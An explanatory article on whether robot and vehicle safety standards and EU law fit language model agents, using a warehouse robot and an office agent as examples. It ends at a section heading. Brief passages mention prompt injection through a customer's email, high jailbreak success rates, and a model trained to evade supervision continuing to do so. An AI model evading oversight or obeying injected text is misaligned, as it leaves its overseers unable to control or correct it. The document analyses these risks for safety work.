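# What robotics-era autonomy standards get wrong when applied to language model agents

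## What do safety standards for robots and vehicles assume, and what is a language model agent?

Robotics-era standards are the safety standards for industrial robots, service robots, self-driving vehicles and other machines that act on the physical world with little or no human control. Engineering committees wrote most of them before language model agents came into wide use. A language model agent is a system in which a language model, the kind of AI that produces text, plans and carries out multi-step tasks by calling software tools such as an email program or a database. Companies now give agents work that can do real damage when it goes wrong. Robotics-era standards are tempting to reuse for agents because they are the nearest existing rules for machines that act on their own.

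Engineers disagree about whether these standards can be reused for language model agents. The standards were developed for machines with a defined job, a describable workplace and control logic that an assessor could examine, and a language model agent does not obviously have any of these. But McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Safety of Autonomy* that autonomy "does not subvert existing safety processes", although those processes need additions. Some safety engineers go further and say that the standards are right and the mistake is deploying an agent without a defined context.

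### Standards and laws

A technical standard is a published document in which specialists set out agreed definitions, requirements or test methods for a kind of product. Two of the relevant bodies are ISO (the International Organization for Standardization), a federation of national standards bodies, and IEC, its counterpart for electrical technology. At ISO, a technical committee works on a draft until its members reach consensus, and then the national bodies vote on it. According to ISO's *International Standards in process*, the draft and the final draft each need approval from at least 75 percent of the members who vote.

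The people who write these standards are not legislators. Following a standard is voluntary, while a law binds everyone in its territory. BSI's *Robotics* (2025), the British edition of the industrial robot standard, says that compliance "cannot confer immunity from legal obligations".

Laws still rely on standards, mostly because legislators do not want to specify technical details such as the distance between a fence and a robot arm. In the European Union, machinery law sets broad safety goals and leaves the detail to standards. Once the EU cites a standard in its Official Journal, the standard counts as "harmonised", and a manufacturer who follows it is legally presumed to have met the goals it covers. Manufacturers may use other methods, but they must then prove that they have met the goals without the benefit of that presumption. The catalogue of ISS, the Serbian standards institute,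 links the draft standard for service robots to both the EU's 2006 machinery directive and the 2023 regulation that replaces it. The United States has relied on standards more loosely. The trade magazine Heavy Duty Trucking reported that the US Department of Transportation used an industry standard's six levels of driving automation in its policy on automated vehicles, which helped make the standard the reference for the field.

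So a poor fit between a standard and a new technology can have legal as well as engineering consequences. A phrase like "intended use", which a committee chose with machine tools in mind, can determine whether a company may sell a product.

### The main standards

IEC 61508 is the most general safety standard in the group. It covers functional safety, the part of safety that depends on control and protection systems working correctly when needed. It applies to any industry, and more specialised standards are based on it. The second edition (IEC, 2010) replaced the first, from 1998. Voting on a third edition, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (IEC, 2026), closed on 13 November 2026, when the 2010 edition was still the published one.

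ISO 10218 is the standard for industrial robots, and ISO revised both of its parts in 2025. Part 1, *Robotics — Safety requirements* (ISO, 2025), covers the robot as it leaves the factory, and part 2 (ISO, 2025) covers the finished installation. Robots that work among the public fall under ISO 13482, which dates from February 2014. DIN's *Robotics* (2024) lists that standard under its old subject, personal care robots. The successor to ISO 13482, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, is a final draft in the approval phase.

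Three more documents concern vehicles. SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), or J3016, defines the six levels of driving automation. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), or ISO 21448, covers harm caused by cars in which nothing has broken. A second edition was at the working-draft stage in July 2026. UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), or UL 4600, is in its third edition. The engineering association IEEE also has a family of standards on autonomous systems in general, including IEEE 7001 on transparency, IEEE 7007 (2021), which sets out a formal vocabulary for robot ethics, and IEEE 7009 (2024) on fail-safe design.

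| Standard | Subject | Published edition | Central demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | Electronic and programmable safety systems in any industry | 2010 | Determine how dependable each safety function must be, then manage its whole life to reach that level |
| ISO 10218, parts 1 and 2 | Industrial robots and their installation | 2025 | Assess and reduce the risks of the robot and of each application built with it |
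| ISO 13482 | Personal care robots | 2014 | Make physical contact between robot and person safe |
| SAE J3016 | Driving automation on public roads | 2021 | Classify each driving feature by the roles of human and system |
| ISO 21448 | Road vehicle functions that can fall short without a fault | 2022 | Show that no unreasonable risk remains from such shortfalls |
| UL 4600 | Self-driving vehicles and other autonomous products that move | 2023 | Argue for the product's safety across a prescribed set of topics |
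| IEEE 7001 | Transparency of autonomous systems | 2021 | Give each group, from users to accident investigators, a testable level of explanation |
| IEEE 7007 | Ethics in robotics and automation | 2021 | Describe robots and ethical norms in one shared formal vocabulary |
| IEEE 7009 | Fail-safe design | 2024 | Design mechanisms that keep a failing system from doing harm |

These documents serve different purposes. J3016 classifies driving features and sets no safety requirements for them. IEEE 7007 is a reference vocabulary. UL 4600 prescribes the topics a manufacturer must argue about, but UL states explicitly that the standard contains no pass/fail criteria and sets no acceptable level of risk. People who speak of "the robot standards" as a single rulebook usually mean something like ISO 10218.

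### The shared method, applied to a palletising robot

The safety standards in the group share an approach that is easiest to follow with a simple machine, such as a palletising robot. This robot is an arm in a warehouse that lifts cartons off a conveyor and stacks them on pallets inside a fenced cell. A firm bought the arm from a manufacturer, fitted a gripper, programmed the stacking patterns and put up the fence. That firm is the integrator, the party that builds a component, such as a robot arm or a model, into a working application.

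The integrator starts by declaring the cell's intended use, which is the task and conditions it is fit for. An assessor judges the cell against that declaration. Here the intended use might be stacking closed cartons of up to 20 kilograms, in four patterns, with trained operators in charge. ISO's rules for the finished cell also cover misuse that the integrator can reasonably foresee, such as an operator climbing in along the conveyor to straighten a crooked carton.

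A description of the environment comes next. The cell stands indoors on a level floor, and only working adults come near it; ISO 10218 applies only to workplaces that keep the public out. Vehicle engineers write a similar description, called the operational design domain (ODD), of the conditions under which an automated system is designed to work, such as on certain streets, in daylight, and below a certain speed.

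After documenting the job and the setting, the integrator can carry out a hazard analysis, a systematic search for situations in which the system could cause harm and the causes of those situations. For example, the arm could crush someone against a fence post, throw a carton if the gripper lost suction, or start up while a technician was clearing a jam. Both parts of ISO 10218 have an annex that lists significant hazards, but ISO concedes in part 2 that nobody can list them all, because their sources are often unique to the application. A robot that handles a small hot bolt may be more dangerous than one that handles a large box of paper tissues. For each hazard, the integrator estimates how bad the harm could be and how likely it is.

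The integrator then reduces the risks in the order given by ISO 12100, the general standard on machine safety: design the hazard away if possible, guard against what remains, and warn people about the rest. A gripper that keeps its hold when the power fails is a design measure. The fence is a guard, and so is the switch on its gate, which cuts power to the arm when someone opens the gate. The switch has its own circuit, so it works regardless of what the stacking program is doing. Engineers value this kind of independent safeguard, a simpler, separately built component that checks or blocks the actions of a complex one. Cutting the power protects people because an arm at rest is in a safe state, a condition a system can be put into in which it no longer threatens harm. The protection also depends on keeping the gate circuit separate from the robot's controller. If one voltage surge knocks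 out both, that is a common-cause failure, the failure of several supposedly separate components for the same reason.

The integrator then verifies the result, largely by measurement. This includes measuring how long the arm takes to stop from full speed with a full load, and checking whether a person could get from the gate to the arm in that time. Part 1 of ISO 10218 has an annex on measuring stopping time and distance. The last step is to give the customer information for use. Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* describes this as a handbook that explains the whole cell, its intended use and its limits. If the warehouse later wants to stack drums of acid, the declared use no longer covers the job and the analysis has to start again.

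For self-driving vehicles and other complex systems, the manufacturer combines the results in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. UL 4600 is built around the safety case. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) mentions both self-assessment and independent assessment as ways to confirm conformance.

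### Three assumptions

Each step of this method uses the output of earlier steps, so an assumption made in an early step affects all the later ones. Three such assumptions matter for language model agents.

One assumption is *fixed functionality*, which means that the maker or integrator can state before the assessment which tasks the system will perform, and that the system performs only those tasks until someone changes it and repeats the assessment. The declaration of intended use depends on this assumption. So do the concept of misuse, which requires a proper use to depart from, and the handbook, which would otherwise have no limits to report. An ISO committee draft for earth-moving machines excludes machines that continue learning after development, whose behaviour would drift from what the assessor examined.

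The standards also assume a *bounded environment*, meaning that the maker can describe in advance every kind of condition, object and person that matters for safety, and can either keep the system inside that description or detect when it leaves. The hazard analysis and the verification depend on this assumption as much as the environmental description does. Analysts look for hazards among the things the machine can encounter, and test results are a guide to later performance only if later conditions resemble those of the test. McDermid and colleagues give the driverless trains of London's Docklands Light Railway as a case where the assumption holds well, because barriers keep people off the tracks and a signalling system controls the traffic. They also point out that a humanoid robot in a retirement home may be physically the same as one in a factory and still present different hazards.

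The remaining assumption is *inspectable decision logic*. An assessor can follow how the system gets from its inputs to an action well enough to predict what it will do in untested situations and to trace a failure back to its cause. Verification needs this because no test programme covers everything, and engineers fill the gaps by reasoning from the design. Hazard analysis needs it too, because the analyst has to work out what could cause the arm to move when it should not. IEEE's *Advancing Autonomous Robot Development and Adoption Through Standards*, by Craig Schlenoff of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives the example of a mobile robot whose navigation laser fails. Its software suspends every plan that uses the laser, goes through a predetermined set of alternatives, switches to a camera or ultrasound, and lowers the robot's speed because the camera is slower.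 Although this behaviour is fairly sophisticated, an assessor with enough time could review all of the alternatives before the robot ever moved.

The standards hold these assumptions to different degrees, and few hold all three fully. ISO 10218 comes closest, but even there the fixed function belongs to the application rather than the robot. ISO defines an industrial robot as a reprogrammable, multipurpose machine and treats it as partly completed machinery, which has no definite job until an integrator gives it one.

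The vehicle standards are looser. UL 4600 still assumes a clearly bounded task, in which the vehicle travels from a well-defined initial state to a well-defined end state without human intervention. But its lists of things to consider are explicitly incomplete, and design teams have to extend them for their own product and ODD. ISO 21448 exists largely because designers fail to specify everything in advance, and one of the two sources of hazard it covers is a gap in the specification itself. ISO excludes airbags and stability control from the standard because trusted ways of verifying them already exist. J3016 relies on a description of the driving conditions but on almost nothing about the decision logic, because SAE defines its levels by who is supposed to do what. IEEE 7007 is not tied to any application, and IEEE has authorised an extension that would also cover AI software that controls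 no robot.

IEC 61508's treatment of decision logic is changing. BSI's public draft of the third edition sorts AI software into technology classes. Class I is software that engineers can develop and review with existing functional safety methods, and the draft covers it. Class II needs extra methods, and the draft covers it only together with a separate specification. Class III is software for which nobody has identified a sufficient set of methods, and the draft applies its safety levels only to the hardware that runs it.

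McDermid and colleagues relax these assumptions more than most of the documents do. They write that autonomous systems pursue objectives "that can only be partially, or implicitly, defined", and that machine learning makes this worse because developers train the system on examples and never state the objective directly. Their eight-phase method includes a phase for what happens when a system strays outside the conditions it was designed for, because they consider it unrealistic to assume that it never will. But the method keeps the same order of work and still begins by defining the operating context.

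### How a language model agent works

*Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) describes an AI agent as a program that takes in information about its surroundings, reasons about it and does what a user has asked without step-by-step direction. In one example, a user types a request to plan and book two weeks in Bora Bora and within an hour has a complete trip, paid for. This section uses a more ordinary example, an operations agent that handles routine office work for the staff of a company that rents out office equipment. The agent can use the company's email, change records in the customer database, and run almost any program on the computer through a text interface called a command line.

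The agent is built around a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data that can be used for many tasks. The rental company bought access to the model from an AI developer, much as the warehouse's integrator bought an arm, so the company is the integrator of its own agent. The model's only operation is to take a stretch of text and compute a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Because the choice usually involves chance, the same request can produce different text each time. The probabilities come from billions of numbers set by training, not by programmers.

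A model needs a harness to send an email. The harness is the ordinary software around the model that passes it instructions, runs its tool calls and holds its permissions. A tool call is a short piece of structured text in the model's output that names a tool, such as email, and supplies the details, such as a recipient and a message. The harness recognises the format, checks that the agent has permission, and runs the tool.

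At each step, the model works only from its context, the text that the harness sends it. The context has a maximum length, so on a long job the harness must shorten or drop older material. The model keeps nothing from one job to the next, because its parameters don't change while it is in use. Its apparent memory usually consists of notes that the harness stores in files or a database, some of which it copies into a later context.

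Suppose an employee asks the operations agent to update the address of a customer named Halvorsen, who wrote last week about a move, and to confirm the change. The harness builds a context from the company's standing instructions, a description of each tool, some stored notes and the employee's request, and sends it to the model. The model outputs a tool call to search the mailbox for "Halvorsen". The harness runs the search and adds the customer's email to the context, which completes one loop.

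On the next pass, the model outputs a database lookup, which returns two customers named Halvorsen. The standing instructions don't cover this case. The next output could be a question to the employee, another search or a guess. Suppose it is a command to change the record whose telephone number matches the one in the email. The harness runs the command, and the database reports one changed row. The next pass produces the confirmation email, and the one after that produces a short report for the employee. Because the report contains no tool call, the harness stops and shows it to the employee. The harness may also store a note that there are two Halvorsens.

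The palletising robot's integrator could have listed every movement in advance, but nobody at the rental company wrote down this sequence, and another run of the same request might go differently. The harness and the systems behind the tools do limit what the agent can do. Desai and Riedl put much of their trust in APIs, the interfaces through which one program requests data or actions from another, because the receiving system determines which requests to carry out. This constrains the agent when it uses an airline's booking system, but less so on the company's own command line, where it can write and run new programs, or in a database where permission to correct one address may also let it overwrite every other. The customer's email is in the same context as the company's instructions, so a sentence that a stranger wrote in it can change the agent's next tool call.

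## Can a standard built around one defined function cover an agent that takes any request?

A fixed function limits what a safety analyst has to examine. Once the palletising robot's integrator has declared the intended use, the analyst can list the arm's actions, ask how each could go wrong, rate the harm and write a test for it. The rental company's operations agent also has a declared purpose, routine office work for the staff, but what it does depends on what somebody types.

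### The same hazard analysis for a robot and an agent

Engineers often look for hazards with HAZOP (hazard and operability study), a method from the process industries. The analyst takes each function of the system and uses a set of guidewords to ask how it could depart from what the designer intended. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) lists four guidewords: omission (the function doesn't happen when it should), commission (it happens when it shouldn't), too much, and other than.

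Suppose three of the robot's functions matter for safety: holding a carton, moving it, and stopping when someone opens the gate. Applying four guidewords to each function gives twelve questions. "Holding, omission" means the gripper loses suction in mid-swing and throws its load. A carton released at 2 metres per second from a height of 2.5 metres falls for about 0.7 seconds and lands about 1.4 metres away. With a fence 2 metres beyond the arm's reach, the analyst can rate the danger to passers-by as low and the danger to a technician inside the cell as serious.

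"Stopping, omission" is worse, because an arm that keeps moving after someone opens the gate could kill them. It gets the highest severity rating, and the analyst tests it by measuring the arm's stopping time. If the fully loaded arm needs 0.8 seconds to stop and a person walks at 1.6 metres per second, they cover about 1.3 metres before it stops, so the gate has to be further away than that. The analyst may still have missed a hazard, but each of the twelve questions leads to a rating or a test, and the analyst knows when all twelve have been answered.

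The analysis of the operations agent starts just as well. The agent has three tools (email, the customer database and the command line), so there are again twelve questions. The table shows four of them worked through for the request to update Halvorsen's address and confirm the change, next to the robot's equivalents.

| Guideword | Robot moving a carton | Agent sending an email | A request that would make the same email behaviour correct |
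|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | The arm stops halfway and blocks the conveyor | Halvorsen gets no confirmation | Update the address without writing to the customer |
| Commission | The arm starts while a technician clears a jam | A message goes out that the employee didn't ask for | Deal with anything urgent in the inbox |
| Too much | The arm exceeds its set speed | The message goes to 4,000 customers | Announce the new opening hours |
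| Other than | The arm sets the carton down beside the pallet | The message goes to the other Halvorsen | Find out which of the two customers has moved |

The robot's column stays true as long as the robot has the same job, but every entry in the agent's column would stop being an error under some other request that an employee could reasonably make. HAZOP looks for deviations from an intended function, and the agent's intended function isn't known until someone makes a request, long after the analysis. McDermid and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty in a footnote. They say that "deviation" works up to a point for conventional systems, because their scope is narrow enough for analysts to define what the system is deviating from, and they call extending it to general-purpose AI speculative.

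So the analysis becomes too large to complete at hazard identification, before anyone has estimated a probability, and the later steps fail as a result. A wrong email about a delivery slot wastes a trip, while one assuring a customer that a recalled laminator is safe could lead to a fire. Both belong in the same row of the table, so no single severity rating fits the row. Test cases multiply as well. A ten-step job with three tools can follow 3¹⁰ = 59,049 sequences of tools, before counting differences in what each email contains or what each command-line program does. The number of possible runs is finite because the context has a maximum length, but no team could work through them all.

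Engineers do most hazard analysis by hand, which McDermid and colleagues consider unworkable at the scale of general-purpose AI. They suggest using software to inject simulated deviations into a model, and perhaps AI to search for new kinds of deviation. Automation would speed up the search, but someone would still have to decide what counts as a deviation.

An analyst can restore a finite list by ignoring intentions and rating each tool by the worst it could do. The database tool could overwrite every address, and the command line could do nearly anything the computer permits. Such a list helps a company decide which permissions to grant. But it gives the command line the top severity rating for every job, so it can't distinguish safe jobs from dangerous ones.

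Narrowing the job works better. If the company declares that the agent's job is to change a customer's address when an employee asks and to confirm the change with a standard email, engineers can again use the guidewords to identify specific failures, such as choosing the wrong customer, changing several records instead of one, or causing an invoice to go to a stranger. The two Halvorsens become a test case. Safety engineers who defend the standards have this kind of declaration in mind, and the exercise supports them, because the method works again once the company gives up open-ended requests. But the company loses much of what it bought the agent for, and it has to build the restriction into the harness because the model can still produce any other tool call.

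### A "defined task" in EU machinery law

The EU's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, includes a version of the fixed function for machines that adapt. For machines that can act with some autonomy and whose behaviour or logic is at least partly "self-evolving", the control system must not cause the machine to act beyond its "defined task and movement space". The regulation applies from 20 January 2027.

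This rule comes with two further duties. Where software performs a safety function, the control system must allow data on the software's safety-related decisions to be recorded and kept available for a year after collection. The records are only for showing a national authority, on a reasoned request, that the machine complies with the law. It must also be possible at all times to correct the machine so that it stays inherently safe.

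Manufacturers must also include future behaviour in their risk assessment, but only hazards that are foreseeable, when the machine goes on sale, as an "intended evolution" of its behaviour. They therefore need a fairly good idea of how that behaviour will change, which is plausible for a robot that gradually refines its grip on cartons.

None of this binds the rental company, because the law defines machinery as having at least one moving part and a specific application, and a hazard as a potential source of injury or damage to health. The rule would matter directly for an agent that controlled a robot arm, though even then it is uncertain how much it would cover. The testing and certification company Intertek (2025) notes that the EU gives no technical definition of "self-evolving behaviour" and that AI practitioners and lawyers disagree about what it means. Agents are hard to classify because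 the model's parameters stay fixed in use, while the stored notes can change from week to week and alter the agent's behaviour.

The half of the rule that covers movement space is easier to adapt to agents than the other half. A robot's movement space is the volume it may move through. The software counterpart is the set of tool calls that the harness and the receiving systems allow, and engineers can enforce that limit without knowing anything about the model.

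"Defined task" is harder to interpret. If it means the routine office work the company declared, the rule excludes almost nothing. If it means the employee's current request, the agent can go beyond it, but no assessor has seen that request, and someone would have to judge whether writing to both Halvorsens exceeds an instruction to update one of them. An assessor could instead treat the permitted tool calls as the task. Compliance would then be easy to check, but mistakes made with permitted calls would count as staying within the task. Desai and Riedl imagine a business whose sales software mistakenly sells a product for half its value. That sale would count as within the task because the software is permitted to sell products. The rule restricts an agent as it does a palletising robot only if the company declares a narrow task.

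The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, obliges the European Commission to add requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. KAN, a German occupational safety and standards body, reports in *Digital Omnibus on AI* that legislators received this change at short notice and disputed it for a long time.

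### Judging the use or judging the model

McDermid and colleagues distinguish traditional "downstream" safety from the "upstream" work that AI developers do on the model itself, before anyone has settled on an application. In downstream work, engineers take a product in its context of use, identify a hazard such as a syringe pump delivering the wrong dose, and trace its causes to basic faults such as a sticking valve. In upstream work, developers test the model's capabilities and add restrictions when it crosses a threshold. The Google DeepMind framework that McDermid and colleagues reviewed set such thresholds in four areas: autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine learning research.

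The car industry already assesses some parts before their use is known. ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, allows a "safety element out of context", a component that a supplier analyses using assumptions about how customers will use it. McDermid and colleagues see a resemblance to the evaluation of AI models, but they doubt that the approach works well even for cars. One of them advised on an electric motor that could drive either a single wheel or a whole axle, in several combinations. The failure of a motor at one wheel can pull the car to one side in a way that the failure of an axle motor does not. The supplier therefore had to consider every arrangement, which was more work than analysing one actual design. The supplier of a foundation model faces the same problem, with vastly more possible uses to consider.

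People who think that safety can only be judged per use argue that whether an error will hurt someone depends on who is nearby and what relies on the result. A humanoid robot in a care home needs a limit on its contact force, because residents are frail and may move unpredictably. In a factory, the people at risk are mostly maintenance staff, and the most important control may be a way to disable the robot's autonomy before they start work. An authority that approved the robot for general use would have to choose one set of controls or require all of them everywhere.

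Test results are just as hard to interpret without knowing how the agent will be used. McDermid and colleagues compare traditional safety targets, which may allow one unsafe failure in a million operations, with evaluations in which attempts to bypass a model's restrictions succeed tens of percent of the time. That rate looks disastrous for an agent that can make payments, but it may be tolerable for one that drafts meeting summaries for a person to check. On this view, a general certificate would do harm because integrators would take it as evidence about their own application. The safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf has accordingly proposed defining operating domains for AI systems.

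EU law largely follows the per-use view. Apart from bans, the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, imposes its strictest requirements on "high-risk" systems, which are mostly those used in sensitive areas such as recruitment and credit, or as safety components of regulated products. *AI Agents under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) shows that two technically identical agents can face very different requirements. An agent that screens job applications is high-risk, so its provider must show that it meets the legal requirements through a procedure called a conformity assessment, while an agent that summarises meeting notes is subject only to transparency duties.

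An agent sold for any task fits this scheme badly. According to Nannini and colleagues, a provider who can't predict how customers will use a platform can either exclude sensitive uses by contract and by technical means, or design for the strictest foreseeable category. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), published for comment, take a similar position. The legal newsletter datalawgy, in *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, explains that a provider who presents a system as broadly applicable, without consistently excluding high-risk uses, will be deemed to intend them. An exclusion in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples promote those uses. The law firm Arthur Cox adds that the draft extends to agents that coordinate linked actions for a high-risk purpose.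 If the final version keeps these points, a company that advertises an agent for any request will have declared an intended use that carries very demanding requirements.

The first argument for judging the model itself is that some dangers don't show up in any single deployment. The rental company's analysts would look for misdirected invoices. They'd have no reason to check whether the model can find an unknown flaw in a bank's software, and if they did check, they could truthfully report that none of their colleagues will ask it to. A thousand other integrators could report the same. But anyone who stole the model would have that capability and wouldn't be bound by the harnesses and permissions those integrators had relied on.

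Per-use assessment similarly misses faults that many products share. McDermid and colleagues ask what would happen if the booking systems for every mode of transport were affected in the same way at the same time. Each system could have passed its own assessment. Per-use assessment can also miss tendencies that a model acquires in training. Nannini and colleagues warn that a model rewarded for evading supervision may go on doing so even where its instructions forbid it. An integrator can't remove that tendency, and one who has only bought access to the model can't see how the developer trained it.

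Both arguments can be right, because they support different decisions. Evidence of a dangerous capability is a good reason to restrict a model everywhere, since the danger doesn't depend on the integrator, but the absence of such evidence is hardly any reason to think a particular agent will pick the right Halvorsen. The AI Act already divides duties this way. Developers of general-purpose models must document them, and must also carry out adversarial testing on the models that pose the greatest risks. The provider of a high-risk agent has separate duties for the finished system.

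McDermid and colleagues make a similar division. They compare model-level dangers to what aviation engineers call "particular risks", single failures with very wide consequences, such as an engine that bursts and cuts power, hydraulic and fuel lines together. They would have national AI regulators handle these risks and existing regulators in fields such as shipping and medicine judge uses in their own fields.

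They also want developers' findings about models to inform the analysis of each use. For example, AI models are known to sometimes perform worse when conditions differ from those in training. For a self-driving car moved from France to Germany, the analyst would use that finding to ask whether the road signs differ, whether the same sign means the same thing, and whether it is the same size, so that the car can detect it from as far away. This is a promising way to connect the two kinds of work, but the analyst can write those questions because a car has one job. The operations agent's analyst has no comparable list of things to check.

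### When the function changes after approval

The palletising robot gets a new job when someone reprograms it, and that person knows when the change happened. The operations agent's function can change in less obvious ways. The AI developer may replace the model behind the same product name, so the same context leads to different tool calls. A manager may add a line to the standing instructions about not bothering staff with questions, so the agent guesses which of the two Halvorsens is meant instead of asking. The IT department may connect a tool for issuing refunds, and after that, choosing the wrong Halvorsen costs money.

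Accumulated memory can change an agent's behavior without anyone deciding to change it. Suppose that after the first job, the harness stored a note that the agent had found the right customer by matching the telephone number. Months later, two customers in one office building share a switchboard number, and the agent follows the note to the wrong record, even though nobody has edited the instructions, the tools or the model.

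EU law covers changes to existing systems under the term "substantial modification". The AI Act defines this as a change made after a system goes on the market or into service that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment. The change must either affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the purpose for which it was assessed. Anyone who makes such a change to a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties, so a company that adds a tool to an agent it bought could become responsible for the whole assessment. The Machinery Regulation's definition is narrower. The change must create a new hazard or increase a risk, and addressing it must require either new guards or protective devices that involve changes to the safety control system, or extra measures for stability or mechanical strength.

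Under the Blue Guide, the Commission's general guide to EU product rules, a software change makes a product legally new if it meets three conditions: it alters the original functions, type or performance in a way the first risk assessment did not anticipate; it changes the nature of the hazard or raises the risk; and someone supplies the modified product or puts it into service. This test suits a software update with a version number, but Nannini and colleagues argue that it doesn't suit an agent whose behaviour shifts continuously, because there is no single event to assess and the same installation keeps running without anyone supplying it again. They call this the deepest structural tension in the current framework. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report from the think tank CERRE, notes that the EU's AI Office is preparing guidelines on substantial modification.

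Nannini and colleagues sort changes in an agent's behaviour by whether the provider anticipated them. Choosing among documented tools or using information from earlier in a session is not a substantial modification if the provider foresaw, tested and documented it. A system that retrains itself on data from its use is a candidate for reassessment if the assessment did not cover this. The hardest case is what they call emergent behavioural drift, in which the agent combines its tools in ways nobody documented, or its memory gradually moves its work away from what the assessor examined. The telephone-number note is a small example. A provider that declared all memory "foreseen" without testing what the memory does would not meet their condition.

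They conclude that high-risk agents with untraceable behavioural drift cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements. They reason that a provider must show that the system still behaves within the limits of the original assessment. A provider who can't detect departures from those limits can't show this, and so fails the requirements on human oversight, accuracy, robustness, logging and monitoring after sale. They propose that providers should at least save versions of the agent's tools, memory and policies at set intervals, compare its behaviour with a baseline from the assessment, and reassess it when the difference passes a threshold. The draft European AI standards would supply some of the methods.

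The conclusion applies only to high-risk uses, so an agent that corrects addresses is unaffected until somebody asks it to rank job applicants. In April 2026, Nannini and colleagues described the requirements as already binding, but in July the European Union postponed them to 2 December 2027 for sensitive areas such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

The postponement makes the meaning of "change" even more important. High-risk systems that are on the market before those dates will come under the requirements only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of August 2030. If an agent's notes alter its behaviour but its model, tools and harness stay the same, its design arguably has not changed. A private company could put a recruitment agent into service in November 2027 and let its behaviour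 drift for years without having to meet the requirements that the drift would breach.

Whether drift can be traced depends partly on record-keeping. Nannini and colleagues cite a study by Rath, which found that degradation in multi-agent systems can be measured, although it doesn't progress at a steady rate. A single agent should be easier to check. If the harness saves every context and every version of the notes, the rental company can rerun an old request with both the notes from the day of the assessment and today's.

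Because the output varies by chance, the company would need many runs of each. Suppose the agent asks the employee which Halvorsen is meant in 90 of 100 runs with the old notes and in 60 of 100 with the new ones. Chance would almost never produce a gap that large, so the notes have changed the agent's behaviour. The company can't make this comparison if the AI developer has withdrawn the old model, and the results cover only the requests the company thought to repeat. To test the robot in the same way, the company would repeat its four stacking patterns, but for the agent it can repeat only a sample of past requests, and next month's requests may not resemble any of them.

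## Can the environment of a software agent be bounded?

A palletising robot's fence keeps people away from the arm. It also limits what the integrator has to plan for, since little enters the cell except cartons, pallets and trained operators. Nobody can fence off a car's route through a city, so vehicle engineers instead specify in writing the conditions the car is designed to operate in, called its operational design domain (ODD). Some safety specialists want to use ODDs for AI systems in general.

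### How an ODD works for a vehicle

SAE International's *J3016* (2021) defines an operational design domain (ODD) as the operating conditions under which a driving automation system, or one feature of it, is "specifically designed to function". The conditions may concern weather, geography, time of day, traffic or the road. One of SAE's examples is a driverless truck that carries parts from a sea port to a distribution centre 30 miles away. Its ODD consists of the port and the specific roads on that route, in daytime only.

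A manufacturer needs more detail than that to build and test the truck, and ISO 34503 provides a format for specifying it. Its draft, ISO's *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2022), divides the conditions into three groups. Scenery covers everything with a fixed location, such as lanes, junctions and signs. Environmental conditions include weather, light and data connections. Dynamic elements are the other road users and the vehicle itself. ISO published the final standard in August 2023.

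For the port truck, the scenery entries might allow two-lane roads with clear lane lines and exclude roundabouts. The weather entry might allow light rain, which ISO defines as less than 2.5 millimetres an hour. The entry for road users might allow cars and lorries but no cyclists. Entries can depend on one another. In one of ISO's examples, a vehicle may travel at up to 70 kilometres an hour in dry weather but only 40 in rain.

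The draft requires an objective measurement for every condition. Under another rule, a broad entry includes everything beneath it, so a manufacturer who writes "rain" has declared that the vehicle can handle every kind of rain. If the vehicle can handle only light rain, the manufacturer has to write down that limit.

The measurements let the system detect when the vehicle is about to leave its ODD. While driving, the system has to compare the current conditions with the declared ones early enough to respond to any difference. If the rain gets too heavy, the truck can continue in a reduced mode, hand over to a human driver or bring itself to a safe stop. The University of York's *1.1.2 Defining the operating environment*, a guide for safety engineers, requires a manufacturer to demonstrate that the vehicle operates safely within the defined conditions, detects when they no longer hold, and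 then reaches a safe state.

Brief changes in conditions don't necessarily take a system outside the environment it was designed for. SAE describes a motorway feature that needs clear lane lines. When the lines fade for a short stretch, the feature continues by using a digital map and the vehicle ahead. When they fade again for longer, it prompts the driver to take over.

### How ISO 21448 deals with situations nobody has listed

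None of this assumes complete knowledge of the road. ISO's draft states that in practice no ODD covers everything a vehicle may meet where it is deployed, and that this is why objective boundaries and fallback manoeuvres are needed. ISO 21448, the standard for harm caused by cars that have not malfunctioned, goes further and treats unlisted situations as a separate subject.

The 2019 forerunner of that ISO standard sorts driving scenarios into four areas: known and safe, known and unsafe, unknown and unsafe, and unknown and safe. Engineers try to shrink the two unsafe areas. Suppose a car's software detects a person on a skateboard, classifies the person as a pedestrian, and then discards the detection because no pedestrian moves that fast. This scenario is unknown and unsafe until an analyst identifies it or it comes up in a test drive. Engineers can then add a braking system that works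 independently of the faulty detection, or restrict where the feature operates. If the change works, the scenario becomes known and safe.

Engineers look for unknown unsafe scenarios through long test drives, simulations and systematic analysis. ISO asks them to reduce the set of such scenarios "as much as possible with an acceptable level of effort". They must then argue that a vehicle is sufficiently unlikely to encounter those that remain. ISO's 2021 draft adds monitoring of vehicles already on the road and explicitly applies the method to functions that use machine learning.

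An environment is bounded in this sense when engineers know it well enough for dangerous surprises to be rare. This reasoning assumes that surprises arrive by chance. Skateboarders don't seek out the cars that will fail to detect them, so a million uneventful kilometres are some evidence about the next thousand. ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats and deliberate abuse, and its 2021 draft refers attacks to a separate standard, ISO/SAE 21434. That separation is reasonable for a car, because hardly anything on the road is there to deceive it.

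### A boundary in the wrong terms

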